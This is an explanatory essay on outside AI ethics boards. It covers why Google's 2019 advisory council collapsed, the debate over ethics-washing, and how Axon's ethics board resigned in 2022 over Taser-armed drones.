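# Google's 2019 AI advisory council and the limits of outside ethics boards

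## How Google's advisory council was formed and closed in 2019

An outside board is a group of people from outside a company whom the company appoints to examine its conduct or products. Companies call these groups councils, panels or ethics boards, but the name is a poor guide to what the members can do. That depends on four things, which the company may grant or withhold. Access to plans lets members see a product or contract before the public does. Advisory power is the right to be heard, though the company may ignore the advice. A right to publish lets members tell outsiders what they recommended and how the company responded. Binding power lets members make decisions the company must carry out, such as stopping a product. A board can have one of these without the rest. For example, members who have access to plans but may not publish can only try to persuade the company in private. Without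 that access, a right to publish only lets them comment on what has already been reported.

Google announced an outside board for AI, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), on 26 March 2019. Google closed it on 4 April, before its first meeting.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The council grew out of a dispute over military work. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. The following spring, employees protested in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reproduced in sUAS News' *Google employees petition against Project Maven* (2018). They described Maven as a surveillance engine that would detect vehicles and other objects, track their movements and pass the results to the military. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had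 already assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They wanted Google to cancel the project immediately and to adopt and enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

More than 4,000 employees signed and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019 and not renew it, rather than cancel it as the employees had asked.

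The same month Google published its AI Principles. They consist of seven objectives (among them that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias and respect privacy) and a list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
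- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The protesters again got less than they had asked for. The ban covered weapons, not all warfare technology, and in the same document Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The wording leaves it unclear whether software that finds vehicles in drone footage would count as a weapon.

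Principles this broad settle little until someone applies them to a case, and Google had its own employees do this. Six months later, Google described the review process in an update. A "responsible innovation" team that included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, provided technical and specialist knowledge, and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases. By then they had carried out more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, but reviewers changed a few, such as research on visual speech recognition, and held back a handful, including a general-purpose facial recognition service that Google would otherwise have offered to other developers.

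In the update, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, also promised that Google would add an external group of advisers from several disciplines to complement the internal process. The Spanish version of the update dates from December (Walker, 2018). Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, traced the council partly to the backlash over Maven.

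### The design of the council

Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members.

| Member | Position in March 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Behavioural economics and privacy |
| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa | Applied and computational mathematics |
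| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, University of Bath | Psychology, AI and AI ethics |
| William J. Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former US deputy secretary of state | Diplomacy and foreign policy |
| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Language processing, music technology and machine learning |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy and digital ethics |
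| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive, Trumbull, a drone and automation company | Industrial engineering and unmanned systems |
| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank | Public policy |

The council's members were to serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. They were to discuss the hardest problems that arose under Google's AI Principles, and Walker gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

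The council could advise Google, but nothing in the plan let it decide anything. The announcement did not give members the right to see particular products or contracts. NDTV reported that Walker said at the launch that Google wanted to see what agenda the members would set. This suggests some openness about topics, but an agenda is of limited use without the relevant documents. The plan was also vague about publication. Walker encouraged members to share general lessons in their own work, while Google would publish the summary report. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) describes the council as writing reports itself, which is not quite what Walker promised.

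*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, a blog post Bryson wrote after the closure, is the best inside account. Google staff told her they had looked for people who had expertise the company lacked and who differed widely from one another. They also wanted people who would be forceful and critical whatever the consequences, but who could listen and change their minds. Bryson had already guessed that Google had deliberately picked outspoken and controversial people. But the members did not choose one another, and they seem to have agreed to serve before they knew who else would. Bryson recalls an email that "finally revealed" the other names, and admits that she was too busy to look them up until just before a meeting.

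Bryson's post also describes what the council would have done first. Google had drafted a policy on face recognition, an issue over which it had already held back a product, and wanted the members to "stress test" it for a whole day. Bryson reckoned this was at least a quarter of all the time Google expected from them. She meant to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as posture, the acoustics of speech and laughter, or the way someone handles a pen on a tablet. She wrote that ATEAC was an advisory council, not an ethics board, and that Google had never meant it to have executive control. Bryson regretted the closure and is not a neutral witness to what the council might have achieved, but her account of its powers agrees with Walker's.

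### From 26 March to 4 April

Walker presented the council on Tuesday 26 March at a technology conference in San Francisco. Critics objected to James almost immediately. Some complained on social media that Google was courting conservatives at the expense of expertise, and employees on internal message boards called her "intolerant" and said she did not deserve a platform from Google. The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation* also reported that other employees defended the appointment. Some of them wanted a wider range of views, and others thought the council was probably a political creation and therefore needed a conservative.

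At about the same time, President Donald Trump tweeted that he had met Pichai and that they had discussed "political fairness" and Google's commitment to the US military. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have appointed James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right, but offered no evidence beyond the timing. The guess is plausible and compatible with the selection criteria Bryson heard about, since a company can want both a varied council and protection from political criticism.

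On Saturday 30 March Acquisti announced on Twitter that he would not join the council. He wrote that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but "I don't believe this is the right forum for me" to do that work. He gave no other reason and declined to elaborate when Kowitt asked. Two days later, the employees who wrote against James cited Acquisti's departure as a result of the controversy. It may have been, but he mentioned neither James nor Gibbens in his tweet.

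The staff letter, published on the site Medium on Monday 1 April, made one demand, that Google remove James. By 5:30 p.m. Eastern time that day, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, and by the end of Tuesday the organisers counted more than 1,600 employees. Later counts vary by source and date. The organisers reported over 2,300 on the day of the closure, and O'Brien and Lerman, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, put the number above 2,400 a few days later. The copy in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) gives 2,476, so about 2,500 is a fair round number.

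Gibbens drew a different objection, over her military ties. According to the biographies Google (2019) issued with the announcement, she had trained at the US Air Force Academy and managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a military drone. Her company worked for the energy and defence industries. Her appointment was provocative to employees who had spent the previous spring protesting against the use of AI to analyse drone footage, and it reopened the Maven dispute in the month the contract was due to end.

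On Wednesday 3 April, the journalist Kelsey Piper brought the story to a wider public in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (Piper, 2019). She reported petitions to remove both James and Gibbens, though the letter on Medium names only James. She also noted that they were two of the council's three women. The third was Bryson, who, when asked about serving alongside James, had said she knew "worse about one of the other people". Piper added that the seats were unpaid and called them "toothless".

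By now the members were arguing in public about whether to stay. Floridi wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice had been "a grave error" and that he had recommended her removal. He hoped she would resign, but decided to remain on the council himself. Bryson also stayed.

It never took place. On the afternoon of Thursday 4 April, a Google spokesperson told Piper that the company was dissolving the council. Her second report, Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019), printed the statement in full. Google had concluded that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", and it promised to start again and find another way to get outside advice. It did not mention James, Gibbens or the letter in the statement. Google added the same text to Walker's 26 March announcement as an editor's note.

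The organisers celebrated on Twitter, writing "ATEAC is over, and we did this together" (Common Dreams, 2019). Bryson complained to Forbes that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". When Business Insider asked Google about the remark, the company replied with the statement it had already issued.

Yet the employees had asked Google only to remove James from the council. Google could have dropped her and angered conservatives, or kept her and faced a growing petition from its own staff, a dilemma The Verge had described two days earlier. Closing the council avoided that choice, but Google also lost the other members' advice.

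### The letter against James and her reply

The letter, which Gizmodo printed in full, began by describing James's record as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and linked to her tweets as evidence. One tweet concerned the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. James had opposed the bill, and Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez's New Role* quotes her claim that it would "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males".

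The letter also connected James's politics with the council's work. It argued that AI systems do not harm everyone equally and that the harm tends to follow older patterns of discrimination. Its examples included systems that fail to recognise trans people, systems that do not "hear" more feminine voices or "see" women of colour, and systems that police use for surveillance or officials use to profile immigrants. On this view, the people most at risk were those whose protections James opposed, so her views bore directly on the council's subject. The letter said Google should instead have put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions. It also rejected the defence that James was there for "diversity of thought", which it attributed to the person at Google who had taken credit for appointing her. It called this a weaponisation of the language of diversity and argued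 that appointing James endorsed her views as worth including.

The outside supporters included researchers who had studied bias in AI, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Safiya Umoja Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles. One of the letter's drafters told MIT Technology Review anonymously that the objection was not to conservatives as such, and called James a reactionary who denied that trans people exist.

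James answered in the Washington Post, and the Heritage Foundation republished the piece on 11 April. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) explained that she had accepted the invitation because she wanted to contribute a conservative perspective and test her thinking against people who might disagree. She also had an institutional interest, since Heritage relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience and worried about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. She had taken the invitation as a sign that Google meant to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly.

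She wrote that employees had responded with name-calling and character assassination, and she called "bigot" an odd word for a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. In 1961, aged 12, she had been one of two dozen black children who integrated a white junior high school in Richmond, where pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. The employees' hostility reminded her of that intolerance. She wrote that Google had given in to "the mentality of a rage mob". She also argued that because the council never met, the other members had lost the chance to question her about any contradiction they might have seen between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family".

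The two sides barely addressed each other's arguments. James did not discuss her tweets, the Equality Act, or the part of the letter that concerned AI, which was the claim that AI errors fall hardest on particular groups. The letter did not address whether a critic of its position might have improved a council that had no power to decide anything. James treated a seat as an invitation to argue, while the letter treated it as an honour and a share of influence. Google's announcement gave some support to each reading, since it said the company was "honored" to name the members and would use their perspectives to inform its work.

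### What Google did instead

Google kept the internal reviews it had set up in 2018. According to Google's later description of the process, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, using earlier decisions as precedents. A council of senior executives makes decisions that might affect several products. Reviewers consult trusted external advisers, such as human rights experts, "if necessary". Such an adviser may well see more of a given product than ATEAC's members would have seen in a day's meeting. But Google decides when to consult advisers and which ones to choose, and the public has no list of their names from which to raise objections.

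Four years after the Principles, Google moved its responsible innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Google's *2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026) describes two higher-level bodies that the company has added more recently. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves the release of models, and a Futures Council makes recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks. The Futures Council is internal to the company, since its members are Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board of directors.

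Google appears never to have formed another general outside council for AI. It did have an older ethics board, dating from its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, but Forbes reported the day after ATEAC's launch that this board was still secret. Outsiders could not judge what, if anything, it did.

The Principles lasted in their original form until 4 February 2025, when Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, checked an archived copy and found all four exclusions still in place on 30 January. The new text commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, Google's head of AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the revision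 in a blog post, pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI and an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape (quoted in The Star, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025). The weapons pledge had followed a staff revolt in 2018, but management could withdraw it by editing a web page. If ATEAC had survived, its members could have advised against the change but would have had no power to prevent it.

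## The argument over real oversight and ethics-washing

### Why the council failed

Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong with ATEAC. Some thought Google had picked the wrong members, others thought it had designed the council badly, and others thought it should have defended or repaired the council instead of closing it.

The staff letter supports the first view, since its only demand was James's removal. Floridi, who sat on the council, agreed, writing in a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* that Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views". The choice of James explains why the council collapsed so quickly, but we can't tell from it whether a council without her would have been useful. Removing her would also have left the objection to Gibbens unanswered.

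Piper thought the problem was the panel's design. Before the closure, she wrote that Google might not use the panel for guidance on internal matters, and that "What it definitely will be used for is PR". In her second article, for Vox, she argued that unpaid members meeting four times a year could not understand everything Google was doing, let alone give nuanced guidance on it. She thought a better board would meet more often, include more stakeholders and make specific recommendations in public, and that Google would have to say whether it had followed them and why.

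This is a good account of what would probably have gone wrong later, because Walker's plan did not require Google to answer the council's advice. But it does not explain why the council closed. The council had not met, and the staff letter did not ask for it to have more power. Employees who objected to James as an adviser would presumably have objected even more if she had held a veto. Piper's remark about PR also looks too strong, given the plan to spend a day on the face recognition policy.

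*Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, published by MIT Technology Review in April 2019, included the views of more than a dozen people. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer, blamed Google both for inviting James and for shutting the council down instead of dealing with the consequences. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that Google had announced the council without explaining how it chose the members. She thought more context might have changed the discussion.

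Google did not have to close the council, but it is less clear whether it could still have repaired it by 4 April, because one member was publicly calling for another to go. The row over James explains the timing of the closure, which happened because Google was unwilling to take a side. The council's weak design doesn't explain the closure or its timing, but it is the best reason to doubt that much was lost.

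### What the experts proposed

Several contributors to the survey wanted boards to have more authority and work more openly. Rashida Richardson, of the AI Now Institute, a research group, asked companies to publish their criteria for choosing members and specify the board's purpose. Otherwise, she wrote, outsiders could not tell whether a board was a moral compass or "just another rubber stamp". Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, said a board needed the authority to reject projects. He wanted it to base its work on international human rights law, and would have excluded people with a record of discrimination from membership.

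Others cared more about expertise. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, wanted people with professional training in ethics. He noted that ATEAC had only one philosopher, and asked how people would react to a council on AI law with only one lawyer. Buolamwini, who had supported the letter against James, wanted to hear from people with direct experience of AI's harms, and proposed paying communities to review products. These ideas are compatible in principle, but on a council of eight, adding more ethicists leaves fewer seats for people with that experience.

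Raicu thought four meetings a year would have little effect on products that engineers revise continuously, so ethics advice had to come more often. Meg Leta Jones, of Georgetown University, wrote that ethics boards are "nobody's day job" and at worst provide cover. She wanted to support the companies' antagonists instead of "friendly in-house partnerships". More frequent meetings might give advisers more influence, but would also draw them into the kind of partnership Jones distrusted.

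Gregory's veto would also make the choice of members matter much more. A bad appointment does limited damage if the company can ignore its board, but a board that can stop products makes Richardson's demand for open criteria much more pressing. Openness may conflict with early access, since companies that show outsiders unreleased products usually want confidentiality. Jonas Schuett and co-authors later set out these design choices systematically, but the 2019 survey included no method for weighing them against each other. Greenfield doubted that any version of the board would help. He could not imagine a panel's recommendations standing in the way of "what the market demands".

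### Bryson's defence

Bryson thought the critics were judging ATEAC as an ethics board or a body with control over Google, when it was meant to advise the company. In Bryson's view, an advisory group needed members who knew different things, so they did not all have to know about ethics, just as they did not all have to know about law or machine learning.

She also argued in the council's favor that, although governments make and enforce the law, technology companies learn about new dangers early and have a responsibility to act before legislation arrives, so their internal policies affect everyone. The Google staff she spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do, and she expected the council to give them well-informed criticism of their draft policy and possibly even a consensus to act on. Without the council, Google presumably still had its untested policy.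 She believed this left everyone less safe, including the disadvantaged communities in whose name people had attacked the council.

This is a fairly good answer to Lin and to anyone who thinks advice is worthless without a veto. A company can learn something from meeting with eight critics. But Bryson does not explain how anyone outside the council would have known whether Google had listened. Google could have heard the members' objections, kept the policy as it was and published a polite summary of the discussion.

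She also doesn't say why this work needed a publicly announced council. Google could have hired the same eight people as consultants and shown them the same draft. By announcing a council, Google publicly claimed that outsiders were helping it apply its AI Principles, which Walker had described as "an ethical charter". It could hardly then expect people to judge the council only as a source of private advice.

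### The ethics-washing critique

Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review called ATEAC "the most acute example" of ethics-washing in AI, as Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade recall in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025). Ethics-washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct.

Critics of ethics-washing argue that a company responds to criticism that could lead to regulation by adopting ethical principles, hiring in-house ethicists or setting up a board. In their account, the principles are vague enough to permit most of what the company already plans to do, and the board has no power to stop the rest. Legislators and the public see that someone is working on the problem, so the pressure for binding rules falls. This last step is the most damaging and the hardest to prove, because a critic has to show that a law would otherwise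 have come sooner or been stronger.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made that step central to his definition. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation. He had taken part in such a debate as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which spent nine months writing ethics guidelines.

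In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies among the group's 52 members, or 26 including lobbying associations. Only four members were experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, they drew up a list that included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, and automated facial identification. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the entire document. The final guidelines discuss "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. In slides dated 19 March 2019, a week before Google announced ATEAC, Metzinger had already written that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

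His account has some support. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, also sat on the group and complained that industry dominated it. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had worked to get the term removed (the lobbyist declined to comment). The group also suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. This delay fits Metzinger's theory, but a shortage of time would explain it just as well.

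Other details fit the charge of ethics-washing less well. Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but "the best in the world on the subject", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Not all the pressure for cuts came from industry. Floridi and another ethicist on the group, Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw unless the group dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems developing consciousness. The ethics process may have slowed binding rules, but it did not prevent the EU from eventually passing the AI Act, which bans AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights.

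Unlike ATEAC, the group was convened by a public authority and produced a text, so its members could point to what had disappeared from the drafts. ATEAC never got far enough to leave such evidence.

### Ethics-bashing and the fight over a word

If companies use ethics as cover, critics may give up on ethics and rely on law. Bietti (2021), in an article for *Technology Ethics in Action*, warned that this can turn into ethics-bashing, the dismissal of all ethics work as cover, including work that has value. Critics who condemn a company's ethics board as a sham are themselves making a moral argument. Bietti identified three mistakes. Some critics treat law as an alternative to ethics, although people make moral judgements whenever they write or interpret a law. Some equate ethics with self-interested politics, and so let companies decide what the word means. Others set ethics against social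 justice, although a serious ethics has to address inequality.

Bietti still thought the boards usually do little good, because the company controls their funding and limits their work to its existing business. When IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, she attributed the decision to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not to IBM's internal ethics process. She also thought that members often cannot pursue an argument to its conclusion. They may discuss whether a system recognises black faces as accurately as white ones, but not whether the police should have it at all. A good test of ATEAC's planned day on face recognition would have been whether the members could recommend that Google abandon a use altogether.

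Her remaining objection is that even boards that work in good faith and achieve something can persuade the public that a contested practice has become acceptable, and so narrow the debate. This may well happen, but it is a poor test of any particular board. Every improvement a board wins also makes the company look better, so no company board could pass.

Green (2021) surveyed the wider dispute in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. Much of the dispute concerned an article by Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" served Silicon Valley's effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Some readers objected that he had ignored the many scholars and activists who used ethics to expose and resist harm. Noble, another supporter of the letter against James, called the article "All the way correct". Ruha Benjamin,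 a scholar of race and technology, said many people doing critical work did not describe it as ethical AI.

Green concluded that the two camps were largely fighting over who gets to define ethics. In technology companies the word can mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance, so people who agree that a company needs "more ethics" may want quite different things. The ATEAC dispute fits this description. The people who signed the letter asked for justice for those AI was most likely to harm, while Google, on Bryson's account, wanted outsiders to find weaknesses in a policy.

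### Telling a weak board from a cosmetic one

A sincere board with little power and a board that exists for show can look the same from outside. Biddle and colleagues look at behaviour instead of guessing at motives. They say an ethics office has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, cannot easily be replaced, and would quickly disrupt the organisation's main work if it closed. They argue that ATEAC would not have met the last condition even if it had run for longer. Its closure supports their argument, since Google's internal reviews carried on without it.

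They call any office without power "merely symbolic", which is a little hasty, because an adviser may change a decision by making a good argument even if the company would hardly notice the adviser's absence. They do accept that an organisation with a powerless office is not necessarily ethics-washing. Organisations can also fail to live up to their principles for more ordinary reasons. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), on product managers who work with generative AI, lists uncertainty, misaligned incentives and badly defined or under-resourced roles.

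Their framework includes questions an investigator could ask a company, such as whether the office has ever refused a project and whether its members may criticise the company freely. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics owes people an answer, and that silence is some evidence of ethics-washing, though not proof. The table applies similar questions to ATEAC, along with Metzinger's concern about regulation.

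| Evidence | Suggests a sincere but weak board | Suggests a cosmetic board | ATEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Members see plans while the company can still change them | Members hear about finished decisions | Google planned to show members a draft policy |
| Response to advice | The company explains what it accepted and rejected | The company publicises the board but not its advice | Google promised a summary, with no duty to reply |
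| Cost | The company sometimes delays or drops a profitable product | Advice changes only the wording | The council never gave any advice |
| Response to trouble | The company repairs or replaces the board | The company closes it and moves on | Google closed it and appears never to have replaced it |
| Regulation | The company accepts outside rules as well | The company offers the board as a reason to avoid rules | No known example either way |

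The draft policy is the best evidence that Google was sincere. The best evidence against this is that Google did not replace the council, and its later treatment of its own critics also counts against it. Green describes how the company fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after objecting to their paper on the harms of large language models. Because they were employees, the firings do not directly show how Google would have treated outside advisers, but they make its stated wish for forceful critics harder to believe. ATEAC was clearly weak, but the charge that it was only for show remains unproven.

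Researchers have recently begun comparing what AI companies say with what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score 16 companies on promises they had made since 2023. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. But the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) reports a similar gap at the companies behind four major chatbots.

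*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found that only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related term. In 2024 the company's articles mentioned ethics seven times and safety 687 times. These figures suggest that anyone looking for ethics-washing today should also examine claims about safety, though word counts don't measure a company's conduct.

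A company can lack AI governance without ethics-washing. Of the 3,000 companies covered in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*, 44% had an AI strategy but only 10% had publicly committed to a governance framework. Companies that made no commitment may be careless, but they have not broken a promise. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people doing responsible AI work in companies and finds meaningful progress alongside persistent problems. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, but their finding is still hard to reconcile with the view that all corporate ethics work is ethics-washing. None of these studies set out to measure whether an outside board changes a company's decisions. To do that, researchers would need records of what boards advised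 and what the companies did next.

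## Axon's ethics board, its 2022 resignations and what followed

Some of those records exist for Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and dominates the US market for police body cameras. Axon had an outside board from 2018 to 2022. Unlike ATEAC, the board met regularly, saw products before the public did and published some of its advice, so we can compare several of its recommendations with what Axon then did.

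### The board and its rules

Axon launched its AI Ethics Board in April 2018 with eight members. Before the board first met, more than 40 civil rights, technology and privacy groups wrote to the members about the company's products, as Fortune (2018) reported. The groups wanted the members to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical regardless of safeguards. They also wanted a central role for people from heavily policed communities, including people who had been in prison. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some because they were reluctant to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

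Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others. The board had eleven members by June 2019, when it published the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). They included lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that drafted the board's agendas and helped write its reports. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

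The board's operating principles were a list of promises by Axon. The most important was to let the members discuss any technology with substantial ethical risks while Axon was still considering it, before any launch. Axon also promised to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. The members said Axon kept these promises well at first. They sent detailed questions to its engineers and always got the information they asked for. Their main complaint was that Axon's presentations took up too much of the meetings.

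The non-disclosure agreements allowed board members to discuss a product once Axon had made it public, and required them to stay silent about any product Axon abandoned during development. This was a reasonable condition for early access, but it prevents outsiders from counting the cases where the board may have done the most good, by persuading Axon to drop a product before announcing it.

The members advised Axon but had no binding power, and their role was "not to formally approve particular products". Axon promised one or two public reports a year, according to Biometric Update, and the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board* lists three reports on particular technologies.

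### What the members say they changed

The board's best-known advice was against face recognition on body cameras. In the 2019 report, members said that claims of 99% accuracy were meaningless without details of the camera, distance and lighting. They understood that the software performed badly on body cameras, producing both false positives, which match a face to the wrong person, and false negatives, which miss someone who is on the list being searched. It also made more errors with people of colour, women and young people. The members thought that police already treated groups unequally and that the software would make this worse.

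They tested the idea on three relatively sympathetic uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three were harder than they looked. For example, a driver may not feel free to refuse a scan, and most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences.

The members concluded that Axon should not put face recognition on its cameras at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across groups. They left open whether its use could be justified even then. They also opposed any system that police could fully customise, and said no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. Axon pledged that June to follow the recommendation on cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board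 diversity with three new members*.

This was a success for the board, but Axon probably gave up little. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries were too weak to scan faces continuously through a shift. The board did win a public commitment, so Axon would have to explain itself if it ever changed course.

The members later listed other results in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon had promoted legislation to control licence plate readers, set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products, and withdrawn a software tool that collected data from social media sites. This is the members' own account, and they had reasons to think well of their influence. But the withdrawn tool is better evidence of that influence than the coalition, because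 Axon gave up a product. The members acknowledged that Axon had also rejected some of their advice.

### A year spent on one kind of drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot, a plan it called Project ION. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on it.

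The members took the idea seriously. A Taser works only up to about 25 feet, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A Taser fired from a drone might save that person's life without endangering an officer. Several members thought other uses, such as crowd control at protests, deserved no further discussion. The board therefore considered only a pilot in which police would use the drone only when approaching someone would endanger an officer.

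They first designed the safest pilot they could, then asked whether even that should go ahead. A person would always control the weapon, which would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that the shot was lawful. Police would need legislators' permission and would have to release video of each use. Axon could disable the drones of any customer that misused them.

Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. Only three studies said much about cause and effect:

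- In Chicago, officers used force 10% more often overall after they received Tasers, and did not use their guns less. Use-of-force incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
- In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random.
- In Las Vegas, officers chose Tasers over equally or more serious kinds of force, but only in a training exercise where they faced no danger.

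In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, even if Axon adopted every safeguard. Members worried that police already misused ordinary Tasers, including on young children and people in handcuffs. They also feared that officers who saw people only as figures on a screen would find it easier to hurt them. In The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, Friedman added that the United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and that some members could not trust all of them with the product.

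That argument is stronger against selling the drone widely than against a small pilot with carefully chosen departments. The majority seems to have been thinking about what a successful pilot would lead to. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago, was one of the four who voted to let the pilot go ahead.

### The announcement and the resignations

In late May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes a system in which schools would keep drones in their ceilings, in cases resembling smoke detectors. When a teacher pressed a panic button, a remote pilot would fly a drone at the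 attacker, with AI-enabled surveillance helping to find him.

The board had never considered drones in schools, and its members had not yet explained their vote to Axon. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board. When Smith went ahead, the board publicly called the plan dangerous.

Sources disagree about whether Axon paused the project before or after the resignations. An Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, puts the pause on Monday 6 June, after the members had resigned. Barrett dates it to Sunday 5 June, the day before the members published their statement. When Smith announced the pause, he expressed regret that some members had "chosen to withdraw", so the pause probably came after he knew that members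 were leaving but before their public statement. The resignations may have persuaded Axon to pause the project after the board's advice had failed to, though Smith was also facing plenty of other criticism by then.

Nine members signed the statement. Only eight had voted against the pilot, but Jordan-McBride, who had supported it, also resigned. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) describes a board of 13, but the votes add up to 12, and the former members' later report also gives 12.

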